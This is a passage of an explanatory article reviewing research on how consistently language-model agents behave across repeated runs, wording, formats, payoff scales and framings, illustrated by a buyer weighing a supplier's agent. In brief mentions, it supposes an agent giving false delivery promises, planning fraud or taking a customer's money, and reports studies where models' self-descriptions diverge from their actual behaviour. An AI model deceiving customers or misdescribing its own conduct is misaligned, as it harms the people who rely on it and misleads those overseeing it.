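None of the features measures whether an agent told the truth, kept an agreement or passed up a gain that would have come at someone else's expense. An agent can plan every step of a fraud or politely give a false delivery date. Honesty may be as consistent across tasks as planning is, but someone would have to measure it separately.

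Planfulness may be a sign of competence, since it had a correlation of 0.38 with task success. But newer models were also more planful, and they may succeed more often for other reasons.

Unlike the word counts, the action features also depend on GPT-OSS-120B's labels, which Zhao and colleagues checked against a person's labels for 56 steps from eight trajectories. Agreement was 0.30 overall and slightly below 0 for reflection, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Yet the share of reflection in a run was the most consistent across tasks of any surviving action feature, at 0.71. The labelling model evidently detected something that recurs, but it may not be what a person would call reflection.

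### What happens when an agent repeats the same task?

Zhao and colleagues' stability test compares runs on different problems of the same kind. Two runs may therefore differ because one problem was harder or because random sampling led the model to respond differently. Separating these causes requires running an unchanged agent on the same problem several times.

Suppose that two agents each complete 80 of 100 different orders. Agent A has an 80 per cent chance on every order. Agent B always completes 80 of them and always fails on the other 20. One attempt at each order gives both agents the same expected score, but eight attempts at each would separate them:

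| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Orders completed on all eight attempts | About 17% | 80% |
| Orders completed at least once in two attempts | 96% | 80% |

Agent A may fill an order correctly on one run and fail on the same order the next, while agent B gets the same result every time but always fails on certain orders. Agent A's buyer can detect a failure and try again, as long as the mistake is reversible. Trying again doesn't help with agent B, but its buyer can learn which orders to send elsewhere. Real agents may fall anywhere between these two, and a trust score that counts each order once can't show where a particular agent falls.

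The buyer would probably not get a second attempt after paying $40,000 in advance. Before paying, the buyer could ask the supplier's agent to draft the laptop order ten times and check whether it chooses the same model, price and delivery date each time. Ten matching drafts would be reasonable evidence that random sampling isn't a large problem with this order. They would not show that the laptops will arrive, because the agent could repeat the same mistake or false promise ten times.

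Questionnaires suit this repeated test well because researchers can ask a model exactly the same question many times. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven psychological questionnaires, five times in Chinese and five times in English. The answers agreed closely across repetitions, and although Kimi-K2's were less repeatable than most, they were still substantially repeatable. A model's answers differed less between repetitions than they did from other models' answers. Shao and colleagues could identify a model by combining its answers with a record of which questions it had not validly answered.

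Contreras (2026) used more repetitions in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. He wrote 300 questions about tendencies such as refusing harmless requests, agreeing too readily with users and adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered every question 30 times, always in a fresh conversation, for a total of about 225,000 answers.

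Contreras combined 100 of the questions into five scores: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Test-retest reliability was almost perfect, with a correlation of at least 0.965 between repeated runs, even with random sampling switched on. Part of the reason is the averaging that Epstein recommended. Each score combines between 10 and 29 questions, so a single answer can vary more than the score does.

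### Do models behave as they describe themselves?

A measurement can be repeatable and still wrong, as with a bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too high. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, therefore treats repeatability as only one of several requirements for a psychological measurement. Lin cites models that agreed with both "I am an introvert" and "I am an extrovert". A model that gave this contradictory pair of answers every time would have excellent test-retest reliability.

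Contreras therefore compared the models' answers with their behaviour. He wrote 20 ordinary user requests that gave models a chance to be guarded, verbose and so on, and collected five replies to each request from every model, 2,500 in all. A panel of 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies, and three language models judged all 2,500.

People and model judges broadly agreed about how the models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51. But the models' descriptions of themselves had an average correlation of 0.09 with the human ratings (95 per cent confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). For guardedness, the correlation was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick scored slightly below average for guardedness on its own answers, but people rated it far above average. Claude Opus 4.6 scored far below average on its own answers, but people rated it slightly above.

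Verbosity was a partial exception, at 0.40, but with only 25 models even that result was too uncertain to rule out zero. A model's verbosity score also correlated only weakly (0.12) with how many words it wrote.

The human ratings were so noisy that, by Contreras's calculation, even perfectly accurate self-descriptions would have had correlations of only 0.55 to 0.78 with them. After he corrected for this noise, four of the five correlations were still between −0.18 and 0.26, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the weak connection. The confidence intervals for individual traits are wide, so the study supports the weak average more firmly than the result for any one trait.

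Contreras used two questionnaire formats to measure the same tendencies. One used direct questions about whether a model tends to do something, and the other used scenarios with four possible responses. The models' rankings in the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07.

Earlier researchers had found a similar gap using questionnaires designed for people, but the cause may have been that human personality terms fit language models poorly. Contreras tested that explanation by writing questions about behaviour typical of models, and the gap remained. He suggests that the later stages of training lead a model to describe itself in the voice of a helpful assistant without making its behaviour match that description.

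Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, found that models' questionnaire scores also failed to match their behaviour in matters with more serious consequences. They gave 17 models standard questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, then set them related practical tasks. The models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to people who differed only in race, and advised users on moral dilemmas. For sexism and racism, the correlations between scores and behaviour were negative, so choosing the model with the least prejudiced answers could have led to more prejudiced behaviour than ignoring the questionnaire.

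These studies tested replies to requests, not long tasks with tools, but Zhao and colleagues found much the same in agents. They compared their six factors with models' scores on the Big Five, a standard set of human personality traits, and found correlations with an average size of 0.11. Extraversion should go with energetic language, but the correlation between the two was 0.07. Zhao and colleagues put the correlation between people's self-reported traits and matching behaviour at around 0.30.

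The buyer should give very little weight to a statement from the supplier's agent that it is careful with large orders, even if the agent gives the same answer every time.

Asking another language model to check an agent's description of itself may not help much. Models' descriptions of their own responsiveness (how well they adapt to and engage with users) correlated at 0.53 with model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. The difference was statistically significant, but Contreras treats it as suggestive because it rests on 25 models and a single test. If further tests confirm it, a buyer's agent that runs on a language model could accept another agent's description of itself too readily.

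## How much do wording and format change what an agent does?

Shao and Contreras got very repeatable answers, but they asked a model exactly the same question each time. A supplier's agent rarely gets such uniform input. One order might be a sentence asking for 20 boxes of A4 paper, and the next a small table with the same product and quantity. The agent may handle one more reliably than the other, even though both mean the same thing to a person.

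### Why an equivalent request is a different input

A model computes its probabilities from the exact tokens in its input, and "20 boxes" and "twenty boxes" are different tokens. Training usually leads a model to respond similarly to texts with the same meaning, because its training data contains many ways of making the same request, but the probabilities are not guaranteed to be equal. Small differences can also grow, since each token the model produces becomes part of the input for the next one. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) notes that one misread instruction can affect all of an agent's later actions in a multi-step task.

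The same change in wording or format has very different effects depending on how close the agent was to doing something else. Suppose a change of format divides the odds of a correct response by seven. An agent that was right 99 per cent of the time would then be right 93 per cent of the time, but one that was right half the time would drop to 12.5 per cent.

Researchers have tested several kinds of change that leave the task the same:

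- format, such as putting the same words in a sentence, a bulleted list or a table, or changing the spacing and punctuation
- paraphrase, such as "we need 20 boxes delivered" instead of "please send 20 boxes"
- option order, such as listing the cheaper courier second instead of first
- language, such as ordering in German instead of English (the next section covers its effect in economic games).

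Most of these experiments measure accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly. Fewer measure choices that may have no correct answer, such as which product an agent buys or whether it cooperates.

### Effects on accuracy

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) made an early large measurement of the effect of format in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They changed only details such as capital letters, spaces and the punctuation between a label and the text after it. They tried ten formats on each of 53 tasks, and the median gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points. The largest gap, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points across 320 formats. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, so no format was generally good.

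Those models are long out of date, but newer ones are still sensitive to wording. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded the worst drop in accuracy from each kind of change. For typos, split words and similar damage, the worst drops averaged 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5. For paraphrasing, they averaged 0.4 and 5.7 points. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have made it look worse than in ordinary use. But step-by-step reasoning only reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss from damaged wording from 2.8 points to 2.4.

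The kind of rewording also matters. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), shuffling the premises of a logic problem changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Rewriting the premises as well lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by a further 9.1 points and GPT-5's by a further 11.2. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports an extreme case on a legal yes-or-no task where about half the correct answers were "yes". GPT-5.4 answered "yes" 98.7 per cent of the time when the prompt included worked examples in the benchmark's standard format, but 45.5 per cent of the time with a simpler prompt. It got 143 of 154 questions right with the simpler prompt, so its answers in the standard format badly understated its ability.

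Results for tool use are more reassuring. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on requests that required calling the right software tool with the right details. Typos and paraphrases, whether in the request or in the tool descriptions, reduced accuracy by less than 5 per cent. Misleading tool names and descriptions reduced it by about 40 per cent. Most of the models were small open ones, and each task was a single request, so the benchmark doesn't show how errors build up over a long job. Still, for a routine order, a misleading entry in the supplier's tool list is probably a bigger danger than the buyer's wording.

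### Is some of the sensitivity in the scoring?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have often mistaken a fault in their scoring for a fault in the model. Some scoring programs accept only answers in a fixed form, and others ignore what the model writes and compare the probability it assigns to each listed option. Either method can mark a model wrong when it would have given the right answer in its own words. Sclar and colleagues mainly used the second method.

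Hua and colleagues tested seven models with twelve prompt templates and scored the answers twice, once by the usual rules and once with another language model as judge. On one science benchmark, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across the templates was 0.28 under the usual rules and 0.005 with the judge. The average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates was 0.30 under the usual rules and 0.92 with the judge. On mathematics problems, where the rules already recognised equivalent expressions, the two methods gave almost the same result.

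This is good evidence that scoring had exaggerated the problem, but average accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change, if as many go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Hua and colleagues also asked people to judge the answers to samples of questions from all six benchmarks. For 73 per cent of the questions, the answers to all twelve templates were either all right or all wrong. For the rest, whether the answer was right depended on the template, and on the hardest science benchmark this was true of nearly half the questions. Such changes matter to a buyer with one large order to place, who relies on a single answer.

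*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) supports both sides of the argument. Parupudi gave 12 open models the same 3,679 questions under 26 combinations of option order, prompt format and scoring method, with random sampling switched off. Gemma4-31b's score ranged from 31 to 89 per cent. Scoring method mattered most, as Hua and colleagues would expect, but option order mattered even when the scoring stayed the same. On average, the models answered 75 per cent of the questions correctly in the standard set-up, and only 60 per cent correctly in every one of the six option orders.

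The distinction between a scoring fault and a real failure is also less clear for an agent than for a chatbot, because the harness has to read the model's output to carry it out. If a new prompt format leads the supplier's model to write "twenty" where the ordering software accepts only "20", a human judge might call the answer correct, but the order for paper will fail.

### Effects on choices

The effects of wording and format on accuracy may not carry over to behaviour. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents receive different inputs than question-answering models do and can take many more actions, so a model's answers are weak evidence of how it will act as an agent. Studies of choices and attitudes give mixed results.

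Some studies found little effect from paraphrasing. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked models what they would attend to first, for example an unframed watercolour or a healthy dog in a raincoat when it starts to rain. Rewording 262 such questions produced no statistically reliable shift in the priorities of four models. On Jung and colleagues' questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality, most models kept their answers after a rewording about as often as people did. But many models changed their answers when the scale was reversed to run from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". On the sexism questionnaire, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer after the reversal only 19 per cent of the time.

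The order in which products are listed also affects shopping agents. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) offered models two headphones or two coffee machines with the same price, rating and specifications, and added a sentence to the description of one or both. GPT-4o recommended the first product listed in 56 per cent of trials, and in about 65 per cent when the added sentences had little effect on its choice. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), telling an agent to ignore position did not remove such effects.

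Buecheler and colleagues also measured the effect of wording as a price difference, by raising the price of one product until the model chose it only half the time. Writing a figure as a fraction instead of a percentage didn't change GPT-4o's choices. But when one product's description said that 9 out of 10 buyers keep it and the other's said that 1 out of 10 returns it, GPT-4o chose the first more often until it cost about 22 per cent more. The same difference in wording had no effect on Llama 3.3 70B's choices, so a wording change that doesn't affect one model may still affect another.

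### One persona in three layouts

The largest reported effect on behaviour comes from *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026). Language-model agents played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A player therefore scores more in any single round by defecting, but two players who keep cooperating score more than two who keep defecting.

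Ye and colleagues gave every agent a persona, a short description of the character it should play. The persona told the agent to maximise its long-term payoff, study the opponent for patterns to exploit and adjust its strategy to gain an advantage. They wrote it as prose, as a bulleted list and as a table, and ran 30 games with each layout. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself with the same persona, it cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time with the prose version and 23.0 per cent with the bulleted list. Its average payoff was 1.48 points per round lower with the list than with the prose.

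The wording differed slightly between layouts. For example, the prose ended with "while staying competitive" and the bullets with "Stay strategic and competitive". But the table used almost the same phrases as the bullets, and GPT-5.2 cooperated about 97 per cent of the time with the table, so the small differences in wording are unlikely to explain the drop. The software also counted any reply it couldn't read as a defection, which could have distorted the results. The instructions on how to reply were the same for every layout, though, so this probably doesn't explain a gap of 75 points either.

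The other models were sensitive to different changes in wording or format. The table gives the change in each model's cooperation, in percentage points, in games against a copy of itself. Figures in brackets were not statistically significant.

| Model | Persona: prose to bullets | Persona: prose to table | Largest effect of game description | Largest effect of history format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
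| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | (−1.2) | 19.3 | 6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 | 3.3 | (2.7) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 | (9.0) | (13.8) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 | 8.8 | (1.0) |

The fourth column comes from a framing experiment. Ye and colleagues kept the prose persona and the payoffs the same but described the game in standard terms, in moral terms ("cooperate fairly" or "exploit") or in terms of risk. GPT-5.2's cooperation rate was 19.3 percentage points higher under the moral description than under the standard one, so its rate under the standard description was at most 80.7 per cent. In the layout experiment, the same prose persona had produced a rate of 98.2 per cent. The rates probably differ because the two experiments described the game in slightly different words.

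For the last column, the agents saw the earlier rounds as a table or as a narrative, with or without summary statistics. Only GPT-5.2's behaviour changed significantly. This is mildly encouraging for agents that keep notes on past dealings, because it suggests the layout of the notes may matter less than the layout of the standing instructions.

Ye and colleagues also tested the personas against four simple programs. One always cooperated, one always defected, one chose at random, and the fourth, Tit-for-Tat, cooperated first and then copied its opponent's last move. The next table compares the average size of the change across these programs with the change when a model played a copy of itself.

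| Model | Prose to bullets: simple programs | Prose to bullets: own copy | Prose to table: simple programs | Prose to table: own copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 58.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | 42.9 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | 7.4 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

For three of the four models, the bullets had a much larger effect when the model played a copy of itself. This may be because each defection gives the other agent a reason to defect in the next round, so a slightly lower willingness to cooperate can lead to much less cooperation over the whole game. Playing a copy can also hide the effect of a format. With GPT-5.2, the table layout had little apparent effect between copies but changed cooperation by an average of 59 points against the simple programs. Two copies that both start by cooperating may never reach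 the situations in which the layouts lead to different choices.

In a separate simulation of a social network, GPT-5.2 agents were given personas written in either prose or bullet points. They took the same type of action, such as replying or reposting, with both formats in 99.7 per cent of matched decisions. But with prose, the share of their interactions aimed at agents with a different opinion was about 5 percentage points higher. A buyer who recorded only whether an agent replied would have missed this difference.

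This evidence comes from games and simulations with four models. A persona that recommends both long-term gain and exploitation may make a model unusually likely to switch between the two after a small change in the prompt. A supplier's agent with a clear instruction to fill orders may behave much more consistently. Even so, nobody could have told from a cooperation rate of 98.2 per cent that a change of layout could reduce it to 23.0 per cent.

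### What this means for a track record

Suppose the supplier's agent fills 99 per cent of orders correctly when they are written as prose and 80 per cent when they are written as bullet points. The buyer doesn't know this and scores forty orders with the beta formula.

| Layout of the forty orders | Average number of failures | Average score | Chance of no failures at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prose | 0.4 | 0.967 | 67% |
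| Half prose, half bullets | 4.2 | 0.876 | 1% |
| All bullets | 8 | 0.786 | About 0.01% |

The score from the mixed record is too low for prose and too high for bullets. Mixing small stock orders with large special ones caused the same problem earlier, but this mixture is easier to overlook because few buyers would think to record a message's layout.

A record of prose orders alone looks much better. Two-thirds of such records contain no failures, which gives a score of 0.976 and a confidence of 0.96 by TRAVOS's measure. If an update to the buyer's software then starts sending orders as bullets, the agent's true success rate is 0.80. Collecting 400 prose orders first would raise the average score to 0.988, even further from the true rate.

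A buyer that uses a fixed template for its orders has the second problem. If a language-model agent writes each order afresh for the buyer, the first problem is more likely, because the wording will vary even if nobody intends it to. The varied record makes the supplier look worse, but it's more useful if the buyer stores the text of each order with its outcome, because the buyer can then look for wordings that go wrong more often.

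The buyer could order the laptops with the same template it used for the forty small orders. That would remove one difference between the orders, though the buyer can't control the rest of the text the supplier's model reads. The buyer would also learn more from the ten draft orders suggested in the previous section if it worded each request differently, because responses to identical requests vary only through random sampling.

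## Do stakes and framing change choices in economic games?

If the buyer orders the laptops with its usual template, the wording stays the same, but the message now contains $40,000 instead of $100, which might affect what the supplier's agent does. Economic games are useful for testing this because researchers can change the size of the payoffs, or the description of the choice, and keep everything else the same.

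### Why multiplying the payoffs should change nothing

The largest experiment on payoff size uses the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, but players try to minimise penalties instead of collecting points. The table shows one player's penalties.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2 | 10 |
| Player defects | 0 | 6 |

If a player expects its partner to defect with probability *d*, its expected penalty is 2 + 8*d* for cooperating and 6*d* for defecting, a difference of 2 + 2*d* in favour of defecting. Making every penalty 1,000 times as large also makes this difference 1,000 times as large, so defecting still has the lower expected penalty. Over several rounds, cooperating may lead to a lower total because a partner can retaliate against defection, but multiplying every penalty by the same amount still doesn't change which plan has the lowest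 total.

The investment game, also called the trust game, is more like paying a supplier in advance. An investor receives a budget and sends any part of it to a responder. The experimenter multiplies that amount, usually by three, as in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), and the responder decides how much to send back. An investor who sends $10 and gets back $15 of the resulting $30 gains $5. But if the game is played only once, a responder interested only in money keeps all $30, and an investor who expects this sends nothing. The size of the budget again doesn't matter, because the investor gains only if the responder returns more than a third of the tripled amount.

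These arguments apply only to an agent that cares about nothing except the payoffs. Suppose an agent treats betraying a partner as equal to a penalty of 50. It cooperates under the penalties in the table, where defecting saves at most 4, but defects if the penalties are 100 times as large, because defecting then saves at least 200. A change in behaviour therefore means that the original cooperation rate depended on the size of the payoffs, but it is not necessarily a mistake.

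### One game at ten scales

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) multiplied the penalties by ten numbers from 0.01 to 1,000. The penalties were 0, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.1 at the smallest scale, and 0, 2,000, 6,000 and 10,000 at the largest. The prompt described a criminal interrogation and labelled the choices Option A and Option B. The researchers told each agent that there would be ten rounds and that it should minimise its total penalty. They also told some agents that they were cooperative and the others that they were selfish.

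Five models each played against copies of themselves in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic, with four combinations of personas and at ten scales. Each setup was repeated ten times, for a total of 10,000 games and 200,000 decisions. The table shows the percentage of cooperative decisions at six of the ten scales, and the gap in percentage points between each model's highest and lowest cooperation rates across all ten.

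| Model | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7 | 37.9 | 45.2 | 43.5 | 40.7 | 40.1 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 47.6 | 49.4 | 41.6 | 42.2 | 39.9 | 41.1 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79.2 | 69.4 | 77.4 | 75.4 | 73.4 | 68.2 | 19.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8 | 54.0 | 57.6 | 63.3 | 66.3 | 65.3 | 24.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4 | 44.0 | 80.9 | 87.7 | 65.4 | 86.5 | 63.6 |

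Some gap would appear even if scale had no effect, because the rates in ten samples would differ by chance. Han and colleagues therefore shuffled the scale labels 2,000 times to see what gaps chance would produce. For four models, no shuffle gave a gap as large as the real one, and for Claude Haiku 4.5 very few did. But chance alone would probably give a gap of about 5 points with samples of this size, so Claude Haiku 4.5's real sensitivity to scale may be quite small.

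As the penalties grew, Grok and GPT mostly cooperated more, while Qwen cooperated slightly less. The gap is 15.4 points when the five models are pooled, but averages 24.9 points when each model is measured separately, so the pooled figure describes none of them well. Predicting Qwen's response to larger penalties from GPT's would have been misleading.

A model's cooperation rate at one scale can't be reliably inferred from its rates at a few others. Grok cooperated about 87 per cent of the time at scales 10 and 1,000 but only 65 per cent at scale 100. The size of the increase doesn't determine the effect either. The laptop order is 400 times as large as a typical past order, and scale 100 is likewise 400 times scale 0.25. Between those scales, Grok's cooperation fell by 16 percentage points and Gemini's by 14. Between scales 2 and 1,000, a slightly larger ratio, every model's rate changed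 by less than 5 points.

The differences were already present on the opening move, when an agent had seen only its instructions and the penalties. Grok's rate on that move varied by 76 points across the ten scales, so the effect of payoff size didn't depend on one early defection setting off others. Han and colleagues also repeated the Gemini games at four scales and got rates within 4 points of the first set. For that model at least, behaviour was repeatable at a given scale even though it changed between scales.

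*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier, smaller version of the experiment, with three payoff scales and three older models, and also reports that cooperation depended on payoff size.

### Language and personas

The prompt's language affected how often the models cooperated and how much that rate changed with scale. At scale 1, GPT cooperated 86 per cent of the time in English and 50 per cent in Vietnamese, while Grok cooperated 88 per cent in English and 99 per cent in Vietnamese. For four of the five models, cooperation varied most across scales in English. Across scales, Grok's rate in English ranged from 14 to 100 per cent, while Qwen's in French stayed between 33 and 41 per cent. The Arabic and Chinese prompts told the agent to maximise a reward even though the numbers were penalties, which may have caused differences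 involving those two languages.

The persona instructions had even stranger effects. The next table shows how many percentage points more often each model cooperated when told it was cooperative than when told it was selfish. A negative number means the model cooperated more when told it was selfish.

| Model | Scales 0.01 and 0.1 | Scales 0.25 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22.2 | +20.7 |
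| GPT-5.4 Nano | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44.1 | −30.3 |

The story in the prompt may explain some of this. A suspect told to be cooperative might cooperate with the police instead of with the other suspect, and Han and colleagues think this is the most likely reason for Qwen's and Grok's results. If so, the two models followed the instruction but understood it differently than the researchers intended.

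That ambiguity doesn't explain why the effect reversed for Claude and Gemini, because the story was the same at every scale. The instruction to be cooperative made both models less cooperative when the largest penalty was 1 and more cooperative when it was 2.5. The effect didn't reverse for a sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which cooperated much more under the cooperative persona at every scale. Han and colleagues report that model separately because its provider labelled it a preview. Still, an operator can't assume that an instruction tested at one scale will have the same effect at another.

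### Is it the size of the stakes or the look of the numbers?

Most of the large changes happened at or below scale 1, where the penalties were small whole numbers or decimals. A person would see little difference in importance between penalties of 0.06 and 0.6 when neither has a unit. Decimals are also less common than whole numbers in texts about rewards, and a model breaks them into different tokens. The experiment doesn't separate a number's size from its notation, so some of the apparent response to stakes may be a response to notation, like the formatting effects in the previous section.

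Han and colleagues found that writing the penalties with three decimal places instead of two changed Gemini's cooperation by about 1 point, while raising the scale from 0.1 to 1 changed it by 9.6 points. Extra zeros are therefore unlikely to explain the result for Gemini, but nobody has tested the other four models this way, or tried writing the numbers as words.

The payoffs are also hypothetical. The models face no penalty, and the numbers don't represent dollars or years in prison. Han and colleagues' results are good evidence that a cooperation rate measured with one set of payoffs may not apply to another, but much weaker evidence about how an agent would behave if it could take $40,000 from a real customer.

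### Investment games with larger budgets

In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) put GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3 in the investor's position, with budgets of $10, $1,000 and $100,000. The table gives the average share of its budget that each model invested when it had no earlier conversation with the responder.

| Model | $10 | $1,000 | $100,000 |
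|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.2% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 58.3% | 41.7% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.0% | 65.0% | 75.0% |

Only Gemini's share fell at each step. Buyl and colleagues used 36 prompts, presumably twelve for each budget, with one answer to each. Models often invested either everything or nothing, so GPT-4o's drop of about 8 points is equivalent to one answer changing from everything to nothing, and Gemini's drop of 25 points to three. All three models are now old, and the figures are only a hint that some models become more cautious with larger sums.

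These results also cover only the investor, who corresponds to the buyer's agent deciding whether to pay first. The agent whose behaviour we need to predict is the supplier's, which corresponds to the responder, and an investor's choice doesn't show how much a responder would return.

Buyl and colleagues also had the two agents exchange a few friendly messages before some of the games. With the larger budgets, DeepSeek-V3 invested less after these messages than without them. Its behaviour depended on the combination of budget and conversation, so testing each separately could have missed the effect.

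### How do people respond to higher stakes?

In most experiments, raising the stakes changes people's behaviour only modestly. Han and colleagues cite two meta-analyses (pooled analyses of many studies), by Christoph Engel (2011) and by Andrea Larney, Amanda Rotella and Pat Barclay (2019). They cover the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other has no say, and the ultimatum game, in which the other can reject the offer and leave both with nothing. In both games, people offer a slightly smaller share as the sum grows. In other studies that Han and colleagues cite, contributions to a shared fund hardly changed as the stakes rose, and higher incentives reduced the variation in people's behaviour more often than they changed the average.

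Moving from imaginary to real money can have a larger effect, but only in some games. In *Economic Games on the Internet*, the average offer in a dictator game fell from 43.8 per cent with no money at stake to 33.2 per cent with $1, but the amounts people sent and returned in a trust game did not change significantly. *The Effect of $1, $5 and $10 Stakes* (Raihani, Mace and Lamba, 2013) found that players in India were less generous with $10, while stake size had very little effect on players in the United States.

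The prisoner's dilemma gives some stronger results. *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2012) studied the television game show *Golden Balls*, where contestants often played for very large sums. Contestants cooperated less when the stakes were larger. This wasn't a controlled experiment, so the games with large prizes may have differed in other ways too.

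Yamagishi, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap*, ran controlled experiments with 479 residents of suburban Tokyo and 162 students. Each person faced several stake sizes and cooperated more at the lower ones, whatever the actual amounts were. Yamagishi and colleagues suggest that people give up money to feel moral when the amount is small and they can compare it with other amounts. The agent in the earlier example, which treated betrayal as a fixed penalty of 50, would also stop cooperating as the stakes rose, but it would respond to the actual amounts rather than the comparison.

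The language models in Han and colleagues' study did not share such a pattern. Changing the scale moved cooperation by up to 64 points, making some models more cooperative and others less, and much of the change occurred among numbers that people would consider trivial. How people respond to small and large sums is therefore a poor guide to how a particular model will respond. Each game also used only one scale, so the models could not compare a small penalty with a large one, whereas Yamagishi's participants could.

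### Describing the same choice differently

Framing is how a decision is described when its options and payoffs stay the same. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, asked 82 models to vote in an imaginary worldwide ballot. People who choose A always survive, while people who choose B survive only if enough others choose it too. One wording stated outright that A guarantees survival. The other stressed that everyone survives if most people choose B, and left the models to infer that A was safe. Models chose B 4.3 per cent of the time with the first wording and 68.8 per cent with the second.

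The size of the effect depended on the model family. Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while DeepSeek models went only from 25 to 35 per cent. Some models may have failed to work out from the second wording that A was safe. If so, the result is partly a failure of reasoning, but it would be just as hard to predict from votes under the first wording.

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used more realistic situations. Its 1,535 scenarios involve risks from AI, and each has the structure of a simple two-player game. In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival country faces the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit them and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate.

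The researchers then added the numerical payoffs to the stories. They tested 14 models this way on the prisoner's dilemma and on Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to back down but both get their worst outcome if neither does. They measured how often the models chose a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by switching alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, that is mutual defection. With the numbers visible, equilibrium play rose by 7.7 percentage points on average, and choices that gave the two players the highest total payoff fell by 10.6 points.

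Models again differed widely around the average. The GPT-5 models, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open models chose the best joint outcome less often, by 15 to 30 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose it more often. Random sampling is unlikely to explain these changes. When Cobben and colleagues ran a subset of the original scenarios five times on 13 models, individual runs matched the model's most common choice 92 per cent of the time.

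Given only the payoffs of 490 prisoner's dilemmas, without the stories, the models chose the equilibrium 91 per cent of the time on average. This is a less clean test of framing, because removing a story can also remove what is at stake. A story about weapons includes civilians who might die, so a model that cooperates only in the story may be responding to a real difference. Still, the result means that a model's behaviour in abstract games is weak evidence of how it will behave in situations with recognisable consequences.

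### Models that hardly respond

Other experiments found very steady behaviour. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a plain one-round prisoner's dilemma. Eight defected almost every time, and the exception was GPT-4o, the oldest. Kundu and colleagues then told the models how similar their partner's decisions were to their own, from 0 to 100 per cent. Six models went from always defecting at 0 to always cooperating at 100. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, while Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at 80 per cent similarity and never at 100.

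Learning that its partner is similar can give a player good reason to change its choice, because a player that expects its partner to choose as it does will expect a better result from cooperating. When Kundu and colleagues changed the payoffs, the language models' behaviour mostly changed as the researchers' mathematical model of this reasoning predicted. This result is more encouraging than Han and colleagues', because a buyer can plan for a change that follows a known rule.

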